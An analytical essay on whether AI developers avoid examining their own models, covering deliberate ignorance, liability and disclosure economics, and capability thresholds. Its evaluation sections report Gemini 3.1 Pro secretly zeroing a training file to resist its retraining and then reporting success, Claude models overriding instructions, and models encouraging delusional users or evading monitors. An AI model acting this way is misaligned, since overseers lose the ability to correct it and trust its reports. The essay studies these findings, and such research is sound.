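# Why AI developers may avoid examining their own models, and whether outside accountability changes how they work

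## What it means for a developer not to examine its own model

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They also do much of the safety testing of their own models, and largely decide for themselves what to test, how thoroughly to test it and what to publish. A bad result can delay a launch, expose the company to lawsuits or damage its reputation, so a developer may sometimes be better off not knowing what a close examination would show. Whether developers act on that incentive is a question of fact, as is whether having to answer to outsiders changes how their engineers work or only the documents the company files.

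### What there is to examine

Engineers train a model's behaviour instead of programming it directly. They choose an architecture, training data and a way of rewarding good answers, and an automatic process then adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model does well by that measure. The engineers can inspect every number and still not know whether the model will explain how to culture a virus or flatter a user who is losing touch with reality. Researchers are working on ways to read behaviour from the numbers, but developers can't yet rely on these methods instead of running the model and watching what it does.

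Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a harmless example in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They found that in very long conversations, Claude models occasionally drift into intense gratitude and then into quasi-spiritual proclamations. OpenAI's models did the same, less often. They list this among the surprising behaviours, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted it from the design of either company's systems.

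A developer can use evaluations, which are planned tests, to examine a model's abilities and tendencies. For example, it can test whether the model could guide an amateur through a dangerous laboratory procedure, or whether it deceives the people it works for when that would help it finish a task. The developer can also review training records and logs of what the model did when its staff used it before release. Outsiders see little of this. Even in a friendly exchange, with some safety filters switched off for them, Bowman and colleagues could not run the tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, because they had no access to that text for OpenAI's models.

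Testing is also never complete. Designing a test scenario involves so many choices that Bowman and colleagues doubt any single team could cover them. Even a diligent developer will therefore normally have gaps in what it knows about its model, and a gap proves nothing without evidence of how it came about.

### Ignorance, chosen and unchosen

Deliberate ignorance means choosing not to obtain information that is available with reasonable effort, because it would be unwelcome. Avoiding information for a different reason doesn't count. In a double-blind drug trial, which the legal theorist Kornhauser discusses in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, the experimenter keeps doctors and patients from knowing who received the drug. Nobody objects, because the aim is a more accurate result. It is just as legitimate for a developer to hide a model's name from the people grading its answers.

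Unintended ignorance means not knowing something because of how work, reporting and rewards are arranged, without anyone having chosen not to know it. It can be hard to distinguish from deliberate ignorance. Kornhauser separates choosing not to know something from choosing something else and not knowing it as a result. He asks whether a student who fills her timetable with psychology, economics and politics has chosen to be ignorant of physics. The same question arises when a developer assigns all its testers to coding ability and so doesn't learn what its model can do in biology. Under the definition used here, the developer's ignorance is deliberate only if it assigned the testers that way partly because testing biology might have produced an unwelcome answer.

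Kornhauser adds that what matters in a group is who holds the information and who makes the decision. A company can have a fact, in the sense that one of its employees knows it, and still make a decision without it.

Suppression means hiding or altering an existing finding. A company that has never examined its model has no findings to suppress, which is a large part of the appeal of not examining it.

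There are also two innocent explanations. One is inability, where no valid test exists. For instance, nobody can yet reliably establish whether a model behaves the same way when it has recognised a situation as a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) drew its main cases from transcripts in which the model never mentioned being tested, and acknowledges that this falls far short of ruling out subtler recognition. Bowman and colleagues published no numbers for strategic deception and self-preservation because their automated tester often failed to set up the scenarios as they intended. Both groups were open about what they could not test. But inability can also suit a developer, which can avoid answering an awkward question for as long as it pays nobody to build a test for it.

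The other innocent explanation is that the test takes more effort than it is worth. Bowman and colleagues left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the programming interface that their tools best supported. They could have rebuilt the tools, but said they judged that the effort was better spent elsewhere.

When a company skips a feasible test, an outsider cannot tell from that alone whether it had other priorities or was avoiding the result. It was avoiding the result if it would have run the same test, at the same expense, had a bad result carried no consequences. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, applied this distinction to AI models. Each model had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before approving a deployment, and Tafveez varied the points deducted for inspecting separately from what a bad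 finding would require. When inspection was free and carried no obligations, all four models inspected every time. Deducting 60 points for inspection, against a reward of 100 for deploying, cut the inspection rate to between 18% and 72%, depending on the model. When inspection was free but knowing brought a duty to fix the problem and a risk of delay or cancellation, OpenAI's o3 inspected only 40% of the time. Its rate rose to 86% when the duty remained but the threat of cancellation was removed. Two of the four models did not react to the threat at all. These results are not evidence about companies, but the design shows that a fair accusation of deliberate ignorance requires separate knowledge of the burden of running a test and the consequences of a bad result.

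### Where looking can fail

Larkfield, an invented developer, is five weeks from launching a new model. It has published a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised extra safeguards, restricted release or a pause. Its biology test has 100 questions about rescuing failed attempts to grow a dangerous virus, and the threshold is 60 correct answers. A score above 60 would probably delay the launch by two months.

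The first possibility is that Larkfield does not run the biology test before launch. The previous model scored 31 and the machines are busy, so a manager moves the test to the month after launch.

Larkfield might instead run the test badly. Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose the team allows one attempt per question, gives the model no search tool and leaves in place the training that makes it refuse questions about viruses. The team accurately records a score of 38, but the same model would have scored 66 with several attempts, proper tools and the refusals removed.

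Elicitation can be weak without any motive, as the 2025 exercise between the two companies illustrates. Bowman and colleagues ran most of their tests on OpenAI's models through a text-only set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. In a separate test of whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. The Anthropic team attributed most of that difference to its own test set-up, which did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. This made OpenAI's models look less dangerous than Anthropic's, although Anthropic had no reason to want that result.

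Now suppose Larkfield runs the test properly and nobody reads the result. An automatic grader writes "66" into a file alongside 400 other numbers, and nobody has opened the file by launch day. Reading is a bottleneck in this work. The misuse scores of Bowman and colleagues are based on roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, and the team relied on AI-written summaries as well as its own reading.

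Finally, somebody may read the result, but it may not reach the person who decides. Larkfield's biologist sees the 66 and tells her team leader. The leader's weekly summary has one line for each test, and the line for biology is "testing complete", which is true but leaves out the 66. The head of product reads the summary and approves the launch.

Any of these failures could be deliberate or accidental. Ordinary records would help to tell which.

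| What went wrong at Larkfield | Evidence that somebody chose it | Evidence that nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| The test did not run | A manager asked what a high score would do to the launch date, then dropped the test | The team had no free machines and dropped tests of every kind, including ones that sales staff wanted |
| Weak elicitation | The same team used many attempts and good tools when it measured coding ability for customers | The team used the same poor set-up for everything |
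| Nobody read the result | Somebody took the biology file off the list of results to review | Reading the file was in nobody's job description, and other files sat unread too |
| The result did not reach the decision-maker | The head of product asked staff to hold biology results until after launch | The summary form had no space for a score |

Most of the table can be reduced to a comparison between tests where a high score is good news (coding, mathematics) and tests where it is bad news (virus culture, break-ins to computer systems). A careless company is careless about both kinds, while a company that is avoiding something is careful about the first and careless about the second. This difference in care is probably the most useful evidence an outsider could ask for, but it isn't proof, because customers ask about coding, few ask about viruses, and staff work on what customers ask about.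 If the team leader had instead changed the 66 to "below threshold", that would be suppression, and a single email might be enough to prove it.

There is also a middle ground that no email will reveal. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) points out that it is much easier for a person to keep a convenient belief when all of his peers hold it too. If everyone at Larkfield assumes the new model is much like the last one, nobody needs to decide whether to examine it.

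### An experiment on people who preferred not to know

The best evidence that people avoid unwelcome facts, even when the facts are free, comes from a laboratory game in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One participant chose between two options, A and B, which set the payments for that participant and an anonymous stranger, who had no say. The game had two versions.

| Option | Chooser receives | Stranger receives, conflict version | Stranger receives, harmony version |
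|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the baseline, everyone knew they were playing the conflict version, and 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. A second group knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but they could click a button, at no charge, to find out which one they were playing. Spiekermann reports that 44% never clicked, and 86% of those took the extra dollar. Of those who clicked and learned they were in the conflict version, only 25% took the extra dollar. Among everyone in the second group who faced the conflict version, 37% made the fair choice, compared with 74% in the baseline.

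Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. Spiekermann reports a more charitable reading from his own joint work, that some people may think fairness demands a sacrifice only when the harm is certain. On that reading, they accept a weaker rule of fairness rather than dodging a stricter one they believe in.

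Participants in the experiment may have stayed ignorant only to avoid the small effort and delay of a click, or because people tend to stay with the default. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment that shares the original paper's main title, removed these explanations by making participants open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The sample was only 54 students, half of whom made the choices while the other half just received money. But 53% of the choosers still picked ignorance, and fair choices in the conflict version fell from 78% to 22%. Unlike in the original, most people who looked and found a conflict took the selfish option anyway, although Larson and Capra could not distinguish that difference from chance.

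Later work has confirmed the effect but found that it varies. *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided easily obtained information and that altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than among people who received the information. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found rates of ignorance between 16% and 73% in 14 studies. In one experiment it reviews, ignorance dropped sharply when the information was shown unless participants declined it. Some studies, including one with Norwegian participants, found no effect. Grossman and Hua also warn that inattention or poor reasoning may explain a sizable portion of the ignorance. So even when a free button reveals a two-line payoff table, researchers cannot assume that everyone who leaves it unread is avoiding it.

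Applying these percentages to AI developers would be a mistake. The participants were individuals who played once, for a dollar, and had only their self-image and perhaps the experimenter's opinion of them to protect. A developer fears delay, lawsuits and headlines, which other people impose. The students could get a certain answer by clicking a free button, whereas Larkfield's biology test takes weeks and produces a score that people can dispute. The same student clicked the button and made the choice, but at Larkfield those tasks fall to different people in different departments. A company also has reasons to look that the students lacked, because a product's faults tend to come out once customers start using it.

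The experimenters also had the advantage of a baseline group, so they knew how people behave when they can see the facts. No one can make the same comparison for Larkfield, because there is no second Larkfield to serve as a baseline.

The narrower conclusion that does carry over is that people who would act decently if they knew a fact may avoid learning it, even without bad intentions. The good character of a developer's staff is therefore weak evidence that they are looking everywhere they should, though the companies' defenders sometimes offer it as reassurance.

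### Unflattering findings that developers have published

Against the suspicion that developers look away stands a good deal of work in which they plainly looked, and then published what they found.

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its filters to let the other's tests run, and both published their results on 27 August. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well behaved as the Claude models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated most with misuse, often giving detailed help with plainly harmful requests in simulated settings. Opus 4 showed many of the same failings on misuse, though it resisted more, and it was one of the two models most prone to encouraging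 users who appeared to be delusional.

OpenAI (2025) described its half of the exercise as a way to keep testing each company's models in new and challenging ways. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI tested Claude models for jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safety training), invented facts, scheming, and whether they followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted. The Claude models generally handled conflicting instructions well, and often declined to answer when they might have been wrong. Bowman and colleagues learned of limitations in their own models from OpenAI's results. When they tested the next version, Opus 4.1, they found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user).

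A year later, Lynch and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations, invented scenarios in which an AI agent might do harm, ran 14 models from six developers through them, and read the transcripts by hand. In one scenario, an AI laboratory plans to train away a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent running the project has objected, and its superiors have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the key file with zeros, so that the training changed nothing, and then reported success. It admitted the substitution only when asked directly. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted covertly once, and none of the ten other models in the comparison did so in any of their 200 runs.

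A competitor's model had the worst result, but Anthropic also published awkward figures about its own models. Claude Opus 4.6 overrode its instructions in 13 of 20 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and Opus 4.5 in 8, though in each case the model told the team what it had done. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models on 20 runs each. They refined the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found a version in which it would override its instructions.

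Given this evidence, the sweeping claim that developers avoid examining their models is false. A company determined not to know about its models' failures would not build tools to find them, release some of those tools publicly, and let its closest rival run its own tests on the models.

The narrower claim, that they avoid particular examinations, could still be true, because published findings carry no information about tests that nobody ran. Bowman and colleagues observe that much of the field's work takes place inside companies and is published late or never. Every model in the 2025 exercise was already on the market, so no result could delay its launch, and GPT-5 was not yet available to test. Both studies mainly tested how models tend to behave in staged situations, not whether they had an ability that would have obliged either company to keep a promise about safeguards. Larkfield could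 publish twenty candid papers on flattery and still skip the biology test. Candour may even benefit a company by earning it a reputation for seriousness, and a finding that covers the whole industry doesn't embarrass any one company very much.

Even good studies can leave models out. The sabotage comparison covers 12 of the 14 models in the study, omitting Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The reason may be as mundane as the one that kept o3-pro out of the earlier exercise, but readers can't tell that from the omission alone.

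Sceptics who assume that a silent developer is hiding the truth and a candid one is merely being selective leave no evidence that could count in a developer's favour. A fairer check would start from a list of the tests the company considered, written before anyone knew the results, with the cost of each test and the reason for dropping any that were not run. If Larkfield dropped the expensive tests and kept the cheap ones, priorities explain the list, but they don't explain dropping a cheap test that could have stopped a launch while paying for expensive ones that could only please customers.

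## When it pays a company not to test

A company with ordinary motives may skip a cheap and useful test because skipping it is more profitable. Economists have modelled this choice, mostly for drugs, pollution and faulty consumer goods. Their models show which features of the law and the market make ignorance profitable, and the main results require only simple arithmetic to follow.

### Larkfield's sums

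Suppose there is a 10% chance that Larkfield's new model has a hazard, such as a weakness that would let thieves take over customers' accounts. A test that would reliably find the hazard costs $1m, and fixing it before launch costs $30m. If Larkfield launches the model with the hazard, other people will suffer $200m of harm.

Larkfield would pay for only part of that harm, because some victims never sue and others cannot prove what caused their loss. Its share also depends on what it knew, since courts tend to be harder on a company that knew of a danger and went ahead. In this example, Larkfield can expect to pay for 10% of the harm if it never tested, and 60% if it found the hazard and launched anyway.

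There is a 10% chance that the hazard exists. If it does and Larkfield launches without testing, the company expects to pay $20m, so the expected cost of not testing (each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability, then added up) is $2m. The test costs $1m. If it finds the hazard, Larkfield can spend $30m on the fix or launch anyway and expect to pay $120m, so it chooses the fix. The 10% chance of spending $30m adds $3m, which brings the expected cost of testing to $4m. Larkfield therefore expects to save $2m by not testing.

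For society the answer is the reverse, because the whole $200m falls on somebody. Not testing costs $20m on average and testing costs $4m.

Larkfield would turn down the test even if somebody else paid for it, because it would expect to spend $3m on the fix, against an expected cost of $2m if it stayed ignorant. Refusing a free test because of what the result might oblige the company to do is deliberate ignorance in the strict sense.

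Testing starts to pay once an untested Larkfield expects to bear more than 20% of the harm, since 10% × 20% × $200m is $4m. The general rule is:

break-even share = (cost of test ÷ chance of hazard + cost of fix) ÷ harm

For Larkfield, that is ($10m + $30m) ÷ $200m. The formula also shows why companies have the least reason to test for unlikely hazards. If the chance of the hazard were 1% instead of 10%, the break-even share would rise to 65%. Testing would still be better for society, whose average cost would be $1.3m with the test and $2m without it.

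Heavier liability for known dangers, like the 60% figure here, makes companies fix the hazards they find but also gives them a reason not to look for them. If Larkfield expected to pay only 10% of the harm whether it knew or not, it would launch with a hazard it had found, because $20m is less than $30m.

### How liability changes the answer

The general theory goes back to Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), and Faure, Visscher and Weber explain it in *Liability for Unknown Risks*. A company that has not studied a risk takes a moderate level of care, suited to the average danger. Research might show that the activity is safer than the company thought, so it can spend less on precautions, or that it is more dangerous, in which case extra care prevents accidents. The research is worth doing if the two expected gains together exceed its cost.

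Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Both gains therefore go to the company, so it does the research exactly when society would want it to.

Under a negligence rule, a company pays damages only if it took too little care, so its incentive to do research depends on how the court decides what care was enough. If the standard is the care a company would have taken after doing all the research worth doing, the company has enough reason to do that research. But if the court considers only what the company actually knew, finding a risk forces the company to spend more on care, which it can avoid by not looking, so some worthwhile research never happens. Faure and colleagues conclude that courts should judge a company by what it should have known, roughly what lawyers call constructive knowledge.

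Larkfield's original figures are similar to that last case. If Larkfield had a duty to test, failing to do so would itself be a fault, and a court could treat the company as harshly as if it had known of the problem. Its expected share of the harm would rise from 10% to 60%. Full strict liability would raise it to 100%.

| Larkfield's situation | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing |
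|---|---|---|
| Pays 10% of the harm if it never tested | $2m | $4m |
| Duty to test (pays 60% if it never tested) | $12m | $4m |
| Full strict liability | $20m | $4m |
| Full strict liability, but Larkfield owns only $35m | $3.5m | $4m |
| Society as a whole | $20m | $4m |

Both reforms give companies a financial reason to test, but each has a weakness. A duty to test works only as well as the list of required tests. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require tests of how long the brake cables last. The regulator left those gaps in the rules for a familiar product, whereas a regulator of AI models would have to write its list before anyone knew what the next model could do.

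Strict liability can keep good products off the market along with bad ones. Faure and colleagues recount that manufacturers would sell a swine flu vaccine only after the US government agreed to be the sole defendant in any lawsuit over the vaccine's side effects. A company that fears unknown risks may keep selling an old product with familiar dangers, even if a new one is safer.

Insolvency is a more serious problem for strict liability, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a term used in Shavell's encyclopedia entry *Liability for Accidents* (2008). If Larkfield owned less than $40m, it would be better off not testing even under full strict liability.

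A leading AI developer could pay $200m without much trouble, but the same problem arises with rarer and larger disasters. A 1-in-100,000 chance of $2 trillion of harm gives society an expected loss of $20m, the same as before. A developer worth $50bn can lose at most $50bn, so its own expected loss is only $0.5m, less than the $1m price of the test. Liability is therefore a poor way to get companies to look for the hazards that worry people most about advanced AI.

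Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, generally favours combining liability with safety regulation, because the threat of a lawsuit deters companies less when victims may not sue or the company could not pay in full, and regulators often lack knowledge about the risk. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, ask whether better-designed liability could still get companies to investigate before launch when they could not pay for all the damage.

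Insurance can weaken the incentive further. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) models companies that can learn about their risks for free, and some still choose not to under strict liability. A company that has not investigated pays an average premium, while one that has investigated pays a low premium if the news is good and a high one if it is bad. A company that dislikes risk may prefer the certainty of the average premium, even though investigating would help it choose the right precautions. Large companies can usually absorb such swings, so this probably matters more for small developers. But the people who make the decisions may be insured too. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to pay from their own pockets.

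### Why forcing companies to publish can reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell show that one obvious remedy, making companies publish whatever they find, can leave the public with less information.

In the model, each firm sells a product that does some amount of harm to its buyers, but the firm does not know how much until it pays for a test. Buyers know how harmful such products are on average, but not whether a particular firm has tested. Initially, firms are not liable for harm, so buyers bear the losses and will pay less for a product they think is dangerous.

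When publication is voluntary, firms publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Buyers become suspicious of silence, but a silent firm may not have tested. Suppose that products do between $0 and $100 of harm per buyer, every amount is equally likely, and half of the firms have tested. Buyers will guess that a silent firm's product does about $59 of harm. Tested firms publish if they found less than that and stay quiet if they found more, which makes the guess correct on average across all silent firms, including those that never tested. If a firm knows its product does $90 of harm, it can therefore stay quiet and buyers will assume its product does about $59.

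The more firms test, the less silence protects those with bad results. If 90% of the firms in this example had tested, the guess would rise to about $76. If all of them had, and buyers knew it, even the second-worst firm would publish to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and buyers would end up knowing every firm's result. Economists call this unravelling. The early models that predicted it assumed that firms already had the information, whereas Polinsky and Shavell let them decide whether to get it.

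Now suppose the law requires firms to publish every result. Testing becomes less valuable for two reasons. A firm can no longer hide a bad result, so bad results cost it more. Buyers also stop being suspicious of silence, because a silent firm that obeys the law cannot have tested. In the example, buyers' guess about a silent firm falls from $59 to the overall average of $50.

Firms still have some reason to test under compulsory disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell define the value of a test in this case as a firm's average profit across all possible results, minus its profit when buyers assume average harm. This value is positive because a firm that knows the harm can set a better price. But it is always less than the value of testing under voluntary disclosure. It is also likely to be less than the value to society, and is exactly half of it when demand falls in a straight line as the price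 rises.

Polinsky and Shavell find that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers all the bad news that firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more and therefore publish more good news. They add that requiring firms to publish would clearly be right if a government could perfectly control how much they tested. A disclosure law for AI developers therefore needs to include a duty to test, or it may reward the developers that know least about their models.

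The model applies only partly to AI. It assumes that the harm falls on the buyers, who therefore care about the results. A company that buys an AI model to write software may not care whether the AI could also help somebody culture a virus, since the victims would be strangers. A developer may therefore lose few sales by staying silent about such hazards. The model also assumes that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has an unpublished result.

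Lee (2026), in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, considers harm that nobody, including the seller, can know about until some customers have suffered it. Under strict liability with ordinary compensation, the seller may test too little because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. Or it may secretly test more than society would want, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices.

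Suppose there is also a 30% chance that an employee would reveal a bad result, and that the publicity would cost Larkfield $100m even if it had fixed the hazard. Testing then costs $7m on average instead of $4m, and the break-even share rises from 20% to 35%. Protecting whistle-blowers may therefore discourage a company from testing, even though it makes bad results harder to hide.

Shavell finds that strict liability gives sellers the right incentive to test, but in Lee's model it would produce the right amount of testing only with punitive damages tailored to the circumstances. A simpler solution is to excuse sellers from liability for harm that was unknowable, though it is hard in practice to distinguish this from harm that the seller deliberately avoided discovering.

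### Reasons to test that the sums leave out

The example so far assumes, unrealistically, that Larkfield gains nothing from a good result. There is a 90% chance that the test finds nothing wrong, and the company could show that result to nervous customers. If a good result brought in a little over $2.2m of extra profit, testing would pay without any change in the law. Larkfield could also lose a similar amount of business by staying silent if customers expect a serious developer to publish its test results. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and most of them say that they test, so buyers have more reason to be suspicious of a company that publishes no results than they would in a market full of small firms.

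Early fixes may also be cheap. The fix costs $30m in the example, but if it cost less than $10m, Larkfield would test even if it expected to pay only 10% of the harm. Some faults in AI models, such as a missing filter, are probably cheap to fix. Others may lie in what the model learned over months of training, and the developer may not know which kind it has until it looks.

Finally, a hazard that Larkfield doesn't find may become public anyway. The company might then have to withdraw the model, repair it in a hurry and win back its customers. Testing pays if this would cost more than $20m on top of any damages. If there is only an even chance that the hazard becomes public and is traced to Larkfield, the cost would have to exceed $40m. Reputation therefore gives a company good reason to look for faults that many customers will run into, but little reason to look for a dangerous ability that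 only a rare criminal might use.

These amounts are small for a large developer, so it is hard to defend the claim that such companies are generally better off ignorant. They have published many unflattering findings, which is what the model would predict for faults that customers would soon have noticed. Companies still have an incentive not to test mainly when the fix is expensive, the hazard is unlikely to come to light, and the people harmed are not customers.

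Competition makes matters worse for each company, though not necessarily for the industry. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides limited resources between getting its product to work and investigating its harms. The more it devotes to investigating harms, the lower its chance of getting the product to work. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI team working on long-term risks. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, but later disbanded it without having delivered that share.

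When several firms compete for a winner-take-all market, each investigates less than a monopolist would, but the chance that at least one discovers the harm can still rise because there are more of them. According to Figueroa and colleagues, much depends on how far luck decides the winner. If nobody can predict who will win, firms worry less about falling behind if they investigate. They worry more when the best-resourced firm nearly always wins, and so leave the investigating to the regulator.

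### What a capability threshold does to the sums

Frontier developers have also made some findings more burdensome for themselves by promising to act on them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes these commitments in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its review of developers' published policies. Developers promise to protect a model better against theft and add safeguards against misuse as it approaches a capability threshold. The policies also set conditions for halting development or deployment if the safeguards are not good enough.

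Suppose the hazard at Larkfield is a dangerous ability, and finding it would trigger a pause that costs $100m in total, including the fix. Testing now costs $11m on average, made up of $1m for the test and a 10% chance of losing $100m. Testing pays only if Larkfield expects to bear at least 55% of the harm when it launches without testing. Under a duty to test, not testing costs $12m on average, which used to be three times the cost of testing but is now only $1m more. If the pause cost more than $120m, Larkfield would lose less by breaking its promise and launching with a hazard it knew about.

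So even a well-intentioned promise to respond severely to bad test results gives the developer a stronger motive to avoid finding them. Thresholds may still be a good idea, since a developer without one might test freely and then ignore the results.

Larkfield could avoid the problem if its policy treated any model as over the threshold until a test showed otherwise. Skipping the test would then guarantee a pause and cost $100m, while testing would still cost $11m. Larkfield would therefore want to test even if nobody could ever sue it.

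Drug regulation works roughly this way, since a company must test a new medicine before selling it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006), the working paper behind their later article, puts the industry's research and development spending at $51.3bn in 2005, most of it on product testing. It also cites an estimate that the 20 largest manufacturers spent $800m in 2003 on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. The two figures cover different years and companies, and trials also measure whether a drug works. Still, the difference suggests how much more companies will spend on testing when they can't sell the product without it. Some countries similarly require a safety case from offshore oil operators before work begins.

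The default only works if a company can gain from learning the truth. Figueroa and colleagues analyse a regulator who can act only after a product is on sale and who needs proof of harm to impose a fine. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, evidence of harm can only bring a fine, so the firm does not investigate. If the regulator can ban such products, a firm could investigate to escape the ban, but it has no reason to do so if the fine for proven harm would take all of its profit. Figueroa and colleagues find that getting firms to investigate sometimes requires rules that allow a ban that looks too cautious or a fine that looks too small.

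Developers have adopted something like the cautious default several times. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that its policy reserves for more dangerous models. It had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule it out. In July 2025, OpenAI did the same for the biological abilities of ChatGPT agent, though it said it lacked definitive evidence of the danger. In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its own policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls.

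In each case, a company accepted extra costs on uncertain evidence, which a developer simply trying not to know would have avoided. But these decisions differ from the default in the example, where a company skips the tests and accepts the consequences, because these companies had run tests and found the results unclear. They also made the classifications themselves and could have decided otherwise.

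A precautionary label may not encourage much testing if the label costs little to accept. Suppose Larkfield has already built the stronger safeguards for an earlier model, and extending them to a new one costs $1m. It can accept the label for $1m, or spend $1m on a test and still face a 10% chance of needing the safeguards, so it will accept the label and skip the test. The public gets the safeguards, but nobody finds out whether they are strong enough for this model.

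Anthropic changed its incentives for testing in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds, dropped the pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Critics can fairly object that this weakened the policy, but it also lowered the cost of a bad finding. In Larkfield's case, if a finding leads to a $30m fix instead of a $100m pause, the break-even share falls from 55% back to 20%. By giving up a strong response to dangerous findings, Anthropic gave itself more reason to look for them, perhaps without intending to. Whether the public is safer depends on two things outsiders cannot observe: whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge when a rival was close behind, and how hard it was looking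 while the pledge was in force.

### Tests too weak to find the hazard

The sums above cover only a developer that runs a working test or none at all. In practice, it can also run a poor one. Suppose Larkfield can buy a test for $0.2m that finds the hazard only one time in five. Under a duty to test, a court that can't judge a test's quality might accept this one and make Larkfield pay for only 10% of the harm if the test missed the hazard.

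| Larkfield's choice under a duty to test | Expected cost to Larkfield | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $12m | $20m |
| Proper test | $4m | $4m |
| Weak test that the court accepts | $2.4m | $16.8m |

The weak test is the cheapest choice for Larkfield but does society little good. Presuming that untested models are over the threshold makes the weak test more tempting. A weak test that lifts this presumption costs Larkfield $3.8m on average, compared with $11m for a proper one. Any rule that rewards testing therefore needs someone who can tell a good test from a bad one.

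Weak tests are common. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests for misuse work only if the testers are better than attackers at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. It also argues that the evaluations of the time were extremely likely to miss important threats or understate what models could do.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, gave examples of companies underestimating their models' abilities in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, on part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, but METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's tests of cyberattack ability with better methods of drawing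 out the model's abilities, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one.

Errors this large could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, but they are not good evidence that anyone wanted a low score. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. He adds that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyberattack abilities, so a better test would have led to the same decision. DeepMind published the higher score itself, which a company avoiding bad news would not do. A developer might also like to advertise a high score for research ability.

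Stein-Perlman also complains that companies do not explain how their results support their conclusions. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on most of the biology tests the company reported, but OpenAI did not explain why it still considered the model below its threshold. Anthropic placed Sonnet 4 below its threshold and mentioned cut-off scores for many tests, but mostly did not explain what the scores meant or which tests it based its decision on.

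The developers did give some reasons. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which implies that it thought they were not there yet. DeepMind said it cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model did not yet help consistently or completely with the key steps in making such weapons. These reasons are reasonable for a model near a threshold, but neither includes the score that would have changed the company's mind. A developer that doesn't fix that score in advance can reinterpret an unwelcome result, which gives it some of the same advantages as not testing.

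The reports also give few details of how the tests were run. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, most companies publish results from before or after they added safeguards, but not both. Results from after the safeguards show whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but not what it could do for somebody who got past the refusals. Larkfield's test with virus questions had the same flaw. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared recent reports on chemical and biological tests with a published reporting standard. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but none listed the elicitation conditions well, such as the tools and the number of attempts the model had.

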